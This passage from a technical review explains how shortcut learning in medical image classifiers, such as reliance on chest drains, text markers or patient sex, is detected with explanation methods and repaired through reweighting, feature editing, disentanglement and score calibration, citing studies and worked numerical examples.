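where z<sub>ij</sub> is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically the activation of i multiplied by the weight of the connection.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs. One measures a shadow in the lung and has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 2. The other detects a text marker and has a value of 1 and a weight of 3. Multiplying each value by its weight gives contributions of 1 and 3, so the neuron's output is 4. If that is the final score, the shadow receives a relevance of 1/4 × 4 = 1 and the marker receives 3/4 × 4 = 3.

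In a larger network, the same inputs feed several neurons. Suppose the final score is 10, and the later layers have assigned 6 of it to this neuron and 4 to another, in which the shadow contributes three times as much as the marker.

| | Original neuron | Other neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to divide | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Lung shadow | 1/4 × 6 = 1.5 | 3/4 × 4 = 3 | 4.5 |
| Text marker | 3/4 × 6 = 4.5 | 1/4 × 4 = 1 | 5.5 |

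Contributions can also be negative. If the shadow contributed 4 and the marker −3, the neuron's output would be 1 and the relevances would be 4 and −3. When positive and negative contributions almost cancel, the shares become very large, so practical versions of the rule adjust the denominator to limit this.

Sensitivity analysis, an older approach, uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. For the original neuron, the gradient is 2 for the shadow and 3 for the marker. On an image without the marker, the marker's gradient is still 3, but its relevance is 0 because the marker contributed nothing to that score. Relevance heatmaps are therefore most likely to reveal a cue on images that contain it.

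A cue can have high relevance even when the decision does not depend on it. In the two-input example, the marker accounts for 3 of the 4 points. If the clinic flags every score above 0.5, removing the marker would lower the score to 1, and the clinic would still flag the image.

### Grouping heatmaps to find strategies

Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, and a reviewer may not notice a pattern spread over hundreds of them. Spectral relevance analysis, with which Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the horse heatmaps, has four steps:

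1. Compute a relevance heatmap for every image in a category.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them easier to compare.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, a method that treats them as points in a network and looks for sets with strong links inside and weak links between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to identify well-separated groups, and have a person inspect each group.

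The eigenvalues are numbers that describe how well the network splits into groups. If it consisted of four separate groups, the four smallest eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would be larger. Real groups overlap, so the analyst looks for a jump from eigenvalues near zero to a larger one. Eigenvalues of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, for example, would suggest four groups.

Grouping the heatmaps revealed that the neural network used image padding to recognise aeroplanes, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories of the photo benchmark by hand. The eigenvalues for aeroplanes had large jumps, and one group of heatmaps was bright along the padded borders. The researchers confirmed the finding by changing how the software filled the padding, which strongly changed the network's output. The problem may have gone unnoticed earlier because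 a bright border on a single heatmap is easy to dismiss as noise.

The method groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies. For horses, it produced two groups for the source tag, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape. A chest drain can enter on either side and at different heights, so its heatmaps might scatter across many small groups and go unnoticed. The analyst also has to decide whether a group represents a shortcut, since heatmaps centred on the lung could reflect either the disease or a tube lying across it.

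### Text annotations in COVID-19 images

A classifier can inherit a shortcut from the foundation model it is built on. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this with PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. They combined 2,597 NIH X-rays of patients without COVID-19 with 535 images from a public GitHub collection, which drew on many sources and included patients with and without the disease. They then trained a small classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings to detect COVID-19.

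The classifier's balanced accuracy, the mean of its sensitivity and specificity, was 88.6% overall. It classified every NIH image correctly. On the more varied GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients who did not have COVID-19. Together, these figures imply that it detected about 90% of the cases there. The overall figure obscured the high false-positive rate because it included the NIH images, which were all negative and apparently easy to recognise.

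To find out why, the researchers examined PubMedCLIP itself with a version of relevance propagation for pairs of images. The similarity of two images is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in their embeddings:

similarity(x, x′) = φ<sub>1</sub>(x)φ<sub>1</sub>(x′) + φ<sub>2</sub>(x)φ<sub>2</sub>(x′) + …

The method traces each number back to the pixels of its image, then combines the results to score how much each pair of locations, one in each image, contributes to the similarity. For pairs of COVID-19 images, much of the similarity came from text annotations that appeared in both.

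This analysis needed neither disease labels nor a record of each image's source. Kauffmann and colleagues concluded that reliance on text explains the high false-positive rate, since images from the GitHub collection could carry similar annotations with or without COVID-19. That is plausible, but heatmaps of example pairs do not show how many false positives the text caused. A direct test would be to cover the annotations and count how many false positives disappear.

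The researchers ran tests of this kind on general image models. CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions, relied on a logo in the corner when comparing pictures of garbage trucks. The accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers put a logo on every picture. Two models trained without captions, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself, but when comparing pictures of fish, they relied on the people holding the fish. The accuracy of the fish classifiers fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins on a balanced set of pictures that all included people.

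These drops are modest, but any classifier built on the same embeddings could have the same problem. The differences between the models suggest that the training method affects which cues a foundation model learns. CLIP's training rewards reading text in an image because the text often helps identify the right caption.

### Edited images described by dermatologists

A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not which of their properties matter. This is a serious limitation for skin cancer classifiers, because a mole's colour, texture and pigment pattern all occupy the same pixels. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used edited images instead of heatmaps in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

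The researchers examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two were academic models, two came from smartphone apps and one was modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition. For each classifier, they trained one generative network on close-up images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and another on ordinary photographs. Each network turned an image into two realistic versions, one that the classifier scored as benign and one it scored as malignant. The training discouraged changes that did not affect the classifier's score.

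Two dermatologists then independently reviewed thousands of these pairs without knowing which version the classifier had scored as malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

The most common difference was darker pigment in the mole, which dermatologists associate with melanoma. Almost all the classifiers also associated it with melanoma. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic model trained only on ordinary photographs, when applied to dermatoscope images.

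Other differences, including hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the whole image, had no obvious connection to the mole. Roxana Daneshjou, a co-author, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier might link hair to melanoma if many of the melanomas in its training data happened to be on hairy skin.

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, and it consistently shifted the classifiers' scores toward malignant. This could mean that the classifiers give more false alarms for people with dark skin, but the darkening could also reflect shadows or camera settings, which the generative networks could not separate from skin tone.

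DeGrave and colleagues checked the pink tint result by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images. DeepDerm, the other academic model, scored pinker images as more benign, and Scanoma, one of the apps, scored them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. Lighting or camera settings can alter colour in the same way, so this is a realistic risk.

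The researchers confirmed only the tint in this way, because they could not reliably change most of the other features one at a time. The evidence about hair and skin texture is therefore weaker. The method can also miss cues that were rare in the images, or that the dermatologists did not notice or could not describe. How often the dermatologists mentioned a feature does not measure how strongly it affects the score, since a barely visible change might have a large effect.

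### Comparing regions across a whole dataset

Some cues are hard for anyone to see, such as the features that reveal a patient's sex in a brain scan. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, proposed a method called OSCAR for these cases. It compares three models:

- the classifier under review
- a baseline classifier trained for the same task on data in which the attribute, such as sex, is not linked to the label
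- a model trained to predict the attribute.

OSCAR divides each image into regions and averages the heatmap values within each one. It ranks the regions by importance for each image, then takes each region's median rank over the test set. These median ranks form a profile of the regions each model generally relies on. If the classifier under review uses sex as a shortcut, its profile should resemble the profile of the model that predicts sex.

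Some resemblance is innocent, because all three models may rely on the middle of the image more than on its edges. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes what the baseline can explain. Let r<sub>TS</sub> be the correlation between the tested classifier and the sex model, and r<sub>TB</sub> and r<sub>SB</sub> their correlations with the baseline. The partial correlation is

(r<sub>TS</sub> − r<sub>TB</sub>r<sub>SB</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>TB</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>SB</sub>²))

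With invented values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.5 / 0.693, or about 0.72. If r<sub>TS</sub> were 0.3, it would be zero, because the baseline would account for all of the resemblance.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on classifiers for fluid around the lungs. In the training data, 4,975 of the 5,000 X-rays with fluid were of women, and 4,975 of the 5,000 without fluid were of men. The partial correlation was 0.90–0.92 for one type of network, depending on how they divided the images, and 0.76–0.80 for another. As they added more men with fluid and more women without it, the correlation fell towards zero. A similar experiment with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease gave a correlation of 0.89.

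The same experiment shows that finding an attribute inside a network is not enough to establish that the classifier relies on it. For one type of network, a simple model could predict sex from the chest X-ray classifier's internal features with an AUC of 0.924 when sex was strongly linked to the label and 0.909 when the data were balanced. This small change occurred even though OSCAR and the classifier's errors both indicated that it relied on sex much less when the data were balanced. The result agrees with the finding by Brown and colleagues that classifiers can contain information about age without depending on it.

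OSCAR still provides only indirect evidence, because two models can rely on the same region for different reasons. For example, fluid and breast tissue both affect the lower part of a chest X-ray. The baseline only partly corrects for this. The method also requires a second classifier, attribute labels and aligned images, and it could miss a shortcut that affects only a small subset of patients.

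### Asking a language model to rate internal features

In a newer approach, researchers break a network's internal activity into many separate features and ask a language model which of them look like shortcuts. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this on collapsed lungs and chest drains in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Half of their 1,152 training X-rays showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

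The classifier used RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays that represents each patch of an image as 768 numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the 768 numbers into 12,288 features and then reconstructs the original numbers from them. Only 64 features can be active for any patch, which encourages each feature to respond to a specific pattern, such as the edge of a tube.

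The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe what each feature highlighted and to rate from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a cue rather than evidence of the disease. It gave 38 features a score of 8 or more, including features that highlighted chest drains, heart monitor wires, text printed on the image and the black strip along its border. When the researchers asked specifically about tubes and similar lines, 24 features scored 8 or more.

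The language model received no drain labels. To check the features it selected, the researchers computed eight directions in RAD-DINO's internal space from images with high and low values for those features. Together, these directions captured 98% of the length of the direction that separates images labelled as having drains from those without, so the automated search had clearly found the drain.

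This shows that RAD-DINO represents drains, but not that the classifier relies on them. The evidence that it does came from a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and disease. The classifier's accuracy was 33.3% in its worst group, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. Each group had only 25 patients, so both figures are imprecise. Drains were also an easy shortcut to find because their link to collapsed lungs is well known. The language model might be less useful for a cue that no one has described, and it could mistake an unfamiliar sign of disease for a shortcut.

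Other recent work tries to distinguish what a network contains from what it uses. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts inside an image model depend on one another. Among the concepts that often appear with a category, it separates those that affect the model's decision from those that do not. Its examples are everyday categories such as freight cars and hummingbirds. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the components of a chest X-ray network that carry out a shortcut, and notes that earlier medical studies demonstrated shortcuts without identifying the mechanism inside the network.

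### Explanations tested on planted cues

The successes described so far do not show how often explanations miss a shortcut or raise a false alarm. To measure these error rates, researchers have to know which features the classifier relies on. They can arrange this by planting a cue in the training data.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a spurious cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To check whether a classifier had learned the cue, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other categories. They counted the classifier as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's category, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

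They then compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2–0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the classifiers estimated bone age. The ideal heatmap highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
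| Flawed classifier, image with tag, compared with ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound classifier, image with tag, compared with ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and sound classifiers, image without tag, compared with each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the classifier used it, but only somewhat less when it did not. A highlighted tag on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut by itself. None of the methods reliably showed that a flawed classifier depended on the blurred background.

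The last row simulates a reviewer who does not know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods would not alert such a reviewer. The numbers support this clearly only for guided backpropagation, since the other three methods produced considerably different heatmaps for the two classifiers. However, a reviewer usually has no sound version of the classifier for comparison, and a difference between heatmaps would not identify the tag as the cause.

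The researchers also tested concept activation, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It did not reliably detect the blur, and it did not flag cues that nobody had defined.

Their experiment with 200 people is stronger evidence about what happens in practice. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told some of them about possible misleading cues. The table shows the median ratings of flawed classifiers.

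| Explanation shown | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who knew about the cues and received concept scores tended to reject the flawed classifier. About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Radiologists reviewing X-rays might do better because they know what the relevant anatomy looks like, but this study did not test them.

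*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some types may reveal unknown cues. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, also found large differences between methods. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart and planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. Ordinary testing would have missed the problem, because AUC rose with the share of images containing the cue and was almost perfect at 100%.

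The researchers evaluated explanations only on images where adding the cue had reversed the classifier's decision, so they knew the cue mattered. They scored each explanation by the share of the cue's pixels that were among the 10% of the image's pixels it rated most important. A random heatmap would score about 0.1.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best of the six methods. SHAP, which hides different combinations of image regions and measures how the output changes, was excellent at finding the tag but much less good with the vertical lines, probably because its regions fit small, compact objects better. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to base its decisions on maps that people can read, gave the most consistent results. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on a cue, so its heatmaps are useless for detecting such reliance.

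These results are more encouraging than those of Adebayo and colleagues, but the two research groups asked different questions. Sun and colleagues knew where the cue was and measured whether the explanation covered it. They did not test whether a person without that knowledge would have recognised the problem.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that developers don't have to treat a heatmap as proof. They can use it to identify a possible cue, then change that cue and observe the output. The padding behind the aeroplanes and the pink tint in the skin images were both found this way. A false alarm then takes some time to check but does not lead to a false conclusion, because a sound classifier's output will hardly change when developers remove a suspected cue such as the tag.

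To check a suspected visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise reviewers to use images that contain it and compute heatmaps for the category the cue is thought to favour. Randomly chosen images may include few or no examples of a rare cue.

This reply works only when an explanation suggests a hypothesis to test. A heatmap centred on the lung may raise no suspicion even if the classifier relies on a chest drain, which often lies across the lung, or on a scanner's noise pattern, which can cover the whole image. Developers therefore still need the other ways of finding possible problems, such as checking records of where the images came from and reviewing the classifier's errors.

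### What a reviewer should accept

The best evidence that a classifier uses a cue is a change in its output when only the cue changes. Developers should both add and remove the cue in many images, chosen by a rule they set in advance. They should also make control edits of the same size elsewhere in the image, as the earlier study of COVID-19 classifiers did.

Evaluators should report how many decisions change at the cutoff the clinic will use. For a chest drain, the most important number is the share of correctly flagged patients who are no longer flagged when the drain is removed from the image. If removing it reverses 30 of 200 correct flags, the rate is 15%. The limits that Adebayo and colleagues used to sort their classifiers are not safety limits. A classifier that misses one in ten patients because a drain is absent could do serious harm, even though a similar rate might count as sound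 in their experiment.

A reviewer should also ask for results from unedited images with and without the cue. If the edits change the output and the classifier also does worse on real patients whose images lack the cue, there is strong evidence that it relies on a harmful shortcut. A performance gap among real patients is not enough to show this by itself.

Evidence that a classifier does not use a cue has to meet a higher standard than evidence that it does. Its decisions may stay the same after the cue is edited because the edit was too crude or left part of the cue in place. Developers can check this by testing the same edits on a second classifier deliberately trained to rely on the cue. If that classifier's decisions do not change either, the test cannot detect reliance on the cue.

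If no decision changes in a test of n images, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 10% for 30 images and 1% for 300. Developers should also report changes in the classifier's score, since several small effects could add up to a wrong decision.

Some cues, such as a patient's age or a hospital's image style, are hard to edit in isolation. A reviewer can instead compare the classifier's results across groups matched on everything except the cue, or compare classifiers trained with and without the link between the cue and the label. Both methods leave more room for other explanations than editing the cue does, so the conclusions should be more cautious.

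A few selected heatmaps should not count as evidence that a classifier uses a cue or ignores it. Neither should a demonstration that the network contains information about the cue, or appears not to. Reviewers often receive even less. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, and concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

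Any finding applies only to the cues, kinds of images and classifier version that the developers tested. Tests can support the claim that a classifier does not rely noticeably on chest drains or side markers, but not that it uses no shortcuts.

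## Repairing a classifier and checking the repair

Once tests confirm that a classifier relies on a shortcut, developers can change its data, its training or its scores, or they can limit where people use it. The choice depends largely on whether they can get cue labels, which record whether each image contains the cue.

| Repair | What developers do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Collect new data | Add cases in which the cue and the condition come apart | Access to such cases and a way to find them |
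| Rebalance | Repeat rare combinations of cue and condition during training | Cue labels for the training images |
| Train for the worst-performing group | Give more weight to the group with the highest errors | Cue labels for training and validation images |
| Separate or suppress the cue inside the model | Change the internal features that carry it | Cue labels for at least a sample of images |
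| Recalibrate by group | Correct the scores separately for images with and without the cue | Cue labels for validation images and for every new patient |
| Narrow the intended use | Exclude settings where the cue misleads | Good results on the cases that remain |
| Refuse release | Keep the classifier out of use | No cue labels |

Restricting a classifier's use helps only if the remaining cases matter. A factory could keep an inspection model that depends on its image software if it locked the software at the tested version. But limiting the chest-drain classifier to the images it classifies most accurately would leave mostly patients whom doctors have already treated. If developers cannot find enough images of untreated patients to repair the classifier, they should not release it, just as the 1990s pneumonia project did not use its neural networks on patients.

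### Training for the worst-performing group

Because ordinary training minimises the average loss, a group that makes up 1% of the data hardly affects the result. Worst-group training, usually called Group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimisation"), sorts the examples by label and cue, which gives four groups for a yes-or-no cue. It then minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

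min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>g</sub> (1/n<sub>g</sub>) Σ<sub>i in g</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

Here n<sub>g</sub> is the number of examples in group g. In an invented example, the cue agrees with the label in 980 of 1,000 images.

| Classifier | Loss where cue agrees (980) | Loss where cue misleads (20) | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the drain | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.138 | 2.0 |
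| Relies on the lung | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favours the first classifier and worst-group training the second.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a more stable version. It learns from all groups at every step but gives more weight to those with high losses so far. To favour small groups, it also adds C/√n<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n<sub>g</sub> is the number of images in the group. The added term is seven times as large for a group of 8 images as for a group of 392.

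The method's main weakness is that a large network can memorise eight images. Its training loss for that group then falls almost to zero, even though it still relies on the cue when classifying new images. Developers therefore have to combine the method with a strong penalty on large parameters and stop training early.

### The Reveal2Revise cycle

Reveal2Revise is a repair procedure that developers repeat until the classifier no longer relies noticeably on the cue. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended it to reduce the work of labelling cues. Each cycle has four steps:

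1. **Reveal.** Software groups images, or features inside the network, by their explanations. An expert decides which unusual groups reflect a cue.
2. **Model the cue.** Developers find a direction in the network's internal space that represents it.
3. **Revise.** They retrain or edit the network to reduce its reliance on that direction.
4. **Re-evaluate.** They test the network with and without the cue.

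The second step can start from a few images known to contain the cue. Let a(x) be the network's internal values for image x, and h the direction that represents the cue. The score h · a(x) estimates how strongly the cue is present. People inspect the highest-scoring unlabelled images, correct the labels and recompute h. For pacemakers on chest X-rays, this score separated images with and without the device with an AUC of 0.98 at one layer of a network, but only 0.70 at an earlier layer. The score also helped find pacemakers that were missing from the existing labels.

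For the third step, developers can add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ(∇<sub>a</sub>f · h)²

The gradient ∇<sub>a</sub>f describes how the output changes with the internal values, so its product with h measures how much the output changes as the cue gets stronger. The coefficient λ sets the size of the penalty. Projection needs no retraining and instead subtracts the cue's direction from the internal values whenever the network makes a prediction. A third method penalises reliance on the pixels that contain the cue and requires a mask showing where they are.

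Pahde and colleagues compared these repairs on skin images. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma images. They then tested three types of network on images without the circle and on images with it.

| Repair | VGG16: accuracy without / with circle | ResNet50: without / with | Vision transformer: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 25% | 87% / 28% | 81% / 27% |
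| Penalty on masked pixels | 82% / 73% | 84% / 51% | 77% / 59% |
| Penalty on the cue's direction | 82% / 64% | 86% / 76% | 81% / 31% |
| Projection | 42% / 58% | 82% / 59% | 81% / 30% |
| Projection only when the cue is detected | 84% / 59% | 87% / 60% | 81% / 30% |

No repair was best for all three networks, and even the best repairs left a gap of 9 to 18 percentage points. Projection halved VGG16's accuracy on ordinary images, probably because the direction it removed also carried evidence of disease. Applying projection only to images with the cue avoided most of this loss.

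Measurements inside the network did not reliably show whether a repair had worked. The penalty on the cue's direction reduced the transformer's measured sensitivity to the circle from 1.47 to zero, but accuracy on images with the circle rose by only four points. On heart tracings to which the researchers had added noise, projection cut false alarms for thickened heart muscle from 43% to 2%, even though the internal measure of reliance rose slightly. Developers should therefore judge a repair by the classifier's decisions. All these results come from planted cues, and real ones may be harder to isolate.

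### Repairs with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs under conditions common in medicine, where images are few and the cue is very strongly linked to the label. They used an artificial task, two tasks with photographs of faces, and two medical tasks. The medical tasks were finding breast cancer in tissue from two hospitals with different stain colours, and judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, which correlates with their size.

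Each dataset except the follicle set had 800 training and 200 validation images. A rare group, such as cancer images from the hospital that mostly supplied healthy tissue, had eight training and two validation images. The table shows accuracy when the methods had correct cue labels, first as the mean over the four groups and then for the worst group.

| Repair | Cancer, two rare groups | Cancer, one rare group | Follicles |
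|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% / 9.2% | 75.4% / 42.1% | 72.5% / 48.1% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 63.2% / 23.0% | 81.8% / 60.5% | 82.7% / 70.8% |
| Worst-group training | 72.6% / 53.9% | 81.0% / 75.6% | 79.2% / 66.7% |
| Projection | 72.1% / 62.6% | 81.5% / 65.3% | 76.6% / 66.7% |
| Penalty on the cue's direction | 81.3% / 68.7% | 75.1% / 54.9% | 79.8% / 66.7% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 78.7% / 45.9% | 75.4% / 36.2% | 83.9% / 66.7% |

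Counterfactual distillation had the highest mean accuracy in six of the nine set-ups. It uses a generative model to edit each image until the classifier's output changes. An expert then checks whether the edit changed the condition. If it changed only something else, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. The method needs no cue labels, but four edits for each of 1,000 images would give an expert 4,000 images to judge. In the experiment, a model trained on balanced data replaced the expert. That gave the method indirect access to information the other methods lacked, so its lead may be smaller in practice.

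The method also failed in one of the cancer set-ups, where mean accuracy did not change and the worst group's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Worst-group training gave the best result for the worst group there, even though developers normally use it from the start and the researchers applied it to classifiers that had already learned the shortcut. Retraining the last layer was also at a disadvantage, because it works best with held-out images and the researchers had none to spare. Retraining improved the follicle classifier by 10 points, with 93 images per group. In the other set-ups, which had eight images per group, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 8.

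Cue labels were also hard to obtain. The researchers tried to generate them with spectral relevance analysis, but could not get usable labels in four of the nine set-ups. In a fifth, only 20% of the labels in one rare group were correct. With automatic labels, the follicle classifier scored lower after the penalty on the cue's direction (68.8%) than without any repair (72.5%).

### Separating the cue from the disease

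With more data, simple rebalancing can work well. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared rebalancing with methods that split a network's internal summary of an image into two parts, one that predicts the disease and one that predicts the cue. A penalty during training discourages statistical dependence between the two parts. They also tested adversarial training, in which a second output learns to predict the cue while the rest of the network learns features that make this prediction fail.

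The experiments used handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. In the X-rays, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. In the retinal scans, the disease was drusen (deposits under the retina) and the cue was a planted image filter. The cue agreed with the label in 95% of training images. The table shows AUCs on a balanced test set, where the cue was uninformative, and a reversed one, where it disagreed with the label in 95% of images.

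| Training method | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, reversed | Retina, balanced | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
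| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The last four rows use different measures of dependence. Müller and Berens concluded that distance correlation combined with rebalancing was best overall. Training with it on the X-rays took 3 minutes, compared with 52 for mutual information. But on the X-rays, the only data with a naturally occurring medical cue, it did no better than rebalancing alone, given the variation between runs. Its advantage over rebalancing alone was clearest on the data with the planted filter.

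Maximum mean discrepancy did badly, and the researchers suggest that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem may be that reducing it does not make the two parts independent. The measure is zero whenever the two parts have the same distribution, even if one is an exact copy of the other.

The benefits also depended on how strong the shortcut was. On the digits, no method helped much until the cue agreed with the label in more than 85% of training images. At 98%, the best methods raised the AUC on the reversed test by 0.25 to 0.30.

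### Chest drains as a calibration problem

All of these repairs except projection involve some retraining. Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that correcting the scores can be enough. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images with a score of 0.7 show the condition. Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores within each group that the network can recognise, such as images with drains and images without them.

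Suppose half the training images show a collapsed lung, 75% of those have a drain, and 75% of the others do not. Among images with a drain, 75% then show a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without. If the lungs in an image are too unclear to help, a calibrated classifier gives it a score of 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without one. The correction converts each score r from its group's rate π<sub>g</sub> to a common rate π*:

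r′ = (π*/π<sub>g</sub>)r / [(π*/π<sub>g</sub>)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π<sub>g</sub>))(1 − r)]

With a common rate of 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Image | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Drain, unclear lungs | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| No drain, unclear lungs | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Drain, lungs look fairly normal | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| No drain, some sign of collapse | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The last two images change places. Real scores are rarely perfectly calibrated, so Kina and Petersen used validation data to fit a separate correction curve for each group. In the fitting, they gave images with a collapsed lung the same total weight as images without one. They also tested a training penalty that applies when patients with the same diagnosis get different average scores depending on whether they have a drain.

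They tested the correction on two sets of CheXpert images, one in which the presence or absence of a drain always matched the diagnosis and one in which it never did.

| Classifier | AUC where drain agrees, before and after | AUC where drain misleads, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, fully trained | 0.995, 0.73 | 0.23, 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen foundation model | 0.89, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.87 |
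| MedImageInsight, frozen foundation model | 0.90, 0.73 | 0.64, 0.89 |

DenseNet must have learned something about collapsed lungs as well as drains, because otherwise a correction based only on the drain could not have produced an AUC of 0.73 in both sets. After correction, the foundation models did better on images where the drain was misleading than on the others, so the correction may have gone too far. For MedImageInsight, the training penalty gave a more even result, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.89. Using both methods together made the results slightly worse, which the researchers could not explain.

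The correction applies the same increasing function to the scores of all images without a drain, so it does not improve the ranking among untreated patients. It can move these patients up a queue relative to treated patients, and more of them may pass a fixed cutoff, but this will also produce more false alarms. To use the correction, the hospital needs to know whether each new patient has a drain.

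The evidence is thin, because each test used only 100 images. CheXpert does not label drains, so the researchers trained a detector to do so. The detector had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images. The researchers kept only the images on which it was most confident, so performance could be worse for patients whose drains are hard to see.

### How a repair can mislead

A repaired classifier may start relying on a second cue, and a test that varies only the original cue would not detect the switch. Müller and Berens warn of this, pointing to the COVID-19 models that had several redundant shortcuts available. Pahde and colleagues used skin images that contained rulers, plasters and skin markings as well as the planted circle. Delzer and Bender found a second cue by accident in the cancer images, where a black bar happened to appear in only one class.

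A fall in average accuracy is also hard to interpret. It may mean that the repair removed real evidence, as with VGG16, or only that the classifier has lost the help of the cue. Take the earlier invented classifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.60 for those without. Suppose a repair changes these figures to 0.88 and 0.82. Among 1,000 cases, 800 of them with drains, the results would be:

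| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases with a drain | 40 | 96 |
| Missed cases without a drain | 80 | 36 |
| Overall sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The repaired classifier misses more cases in total but fewer than half as many untreated ones. Most hospitals would probably prefer it, since an untreated collapse is much more dangerous than a treated one.

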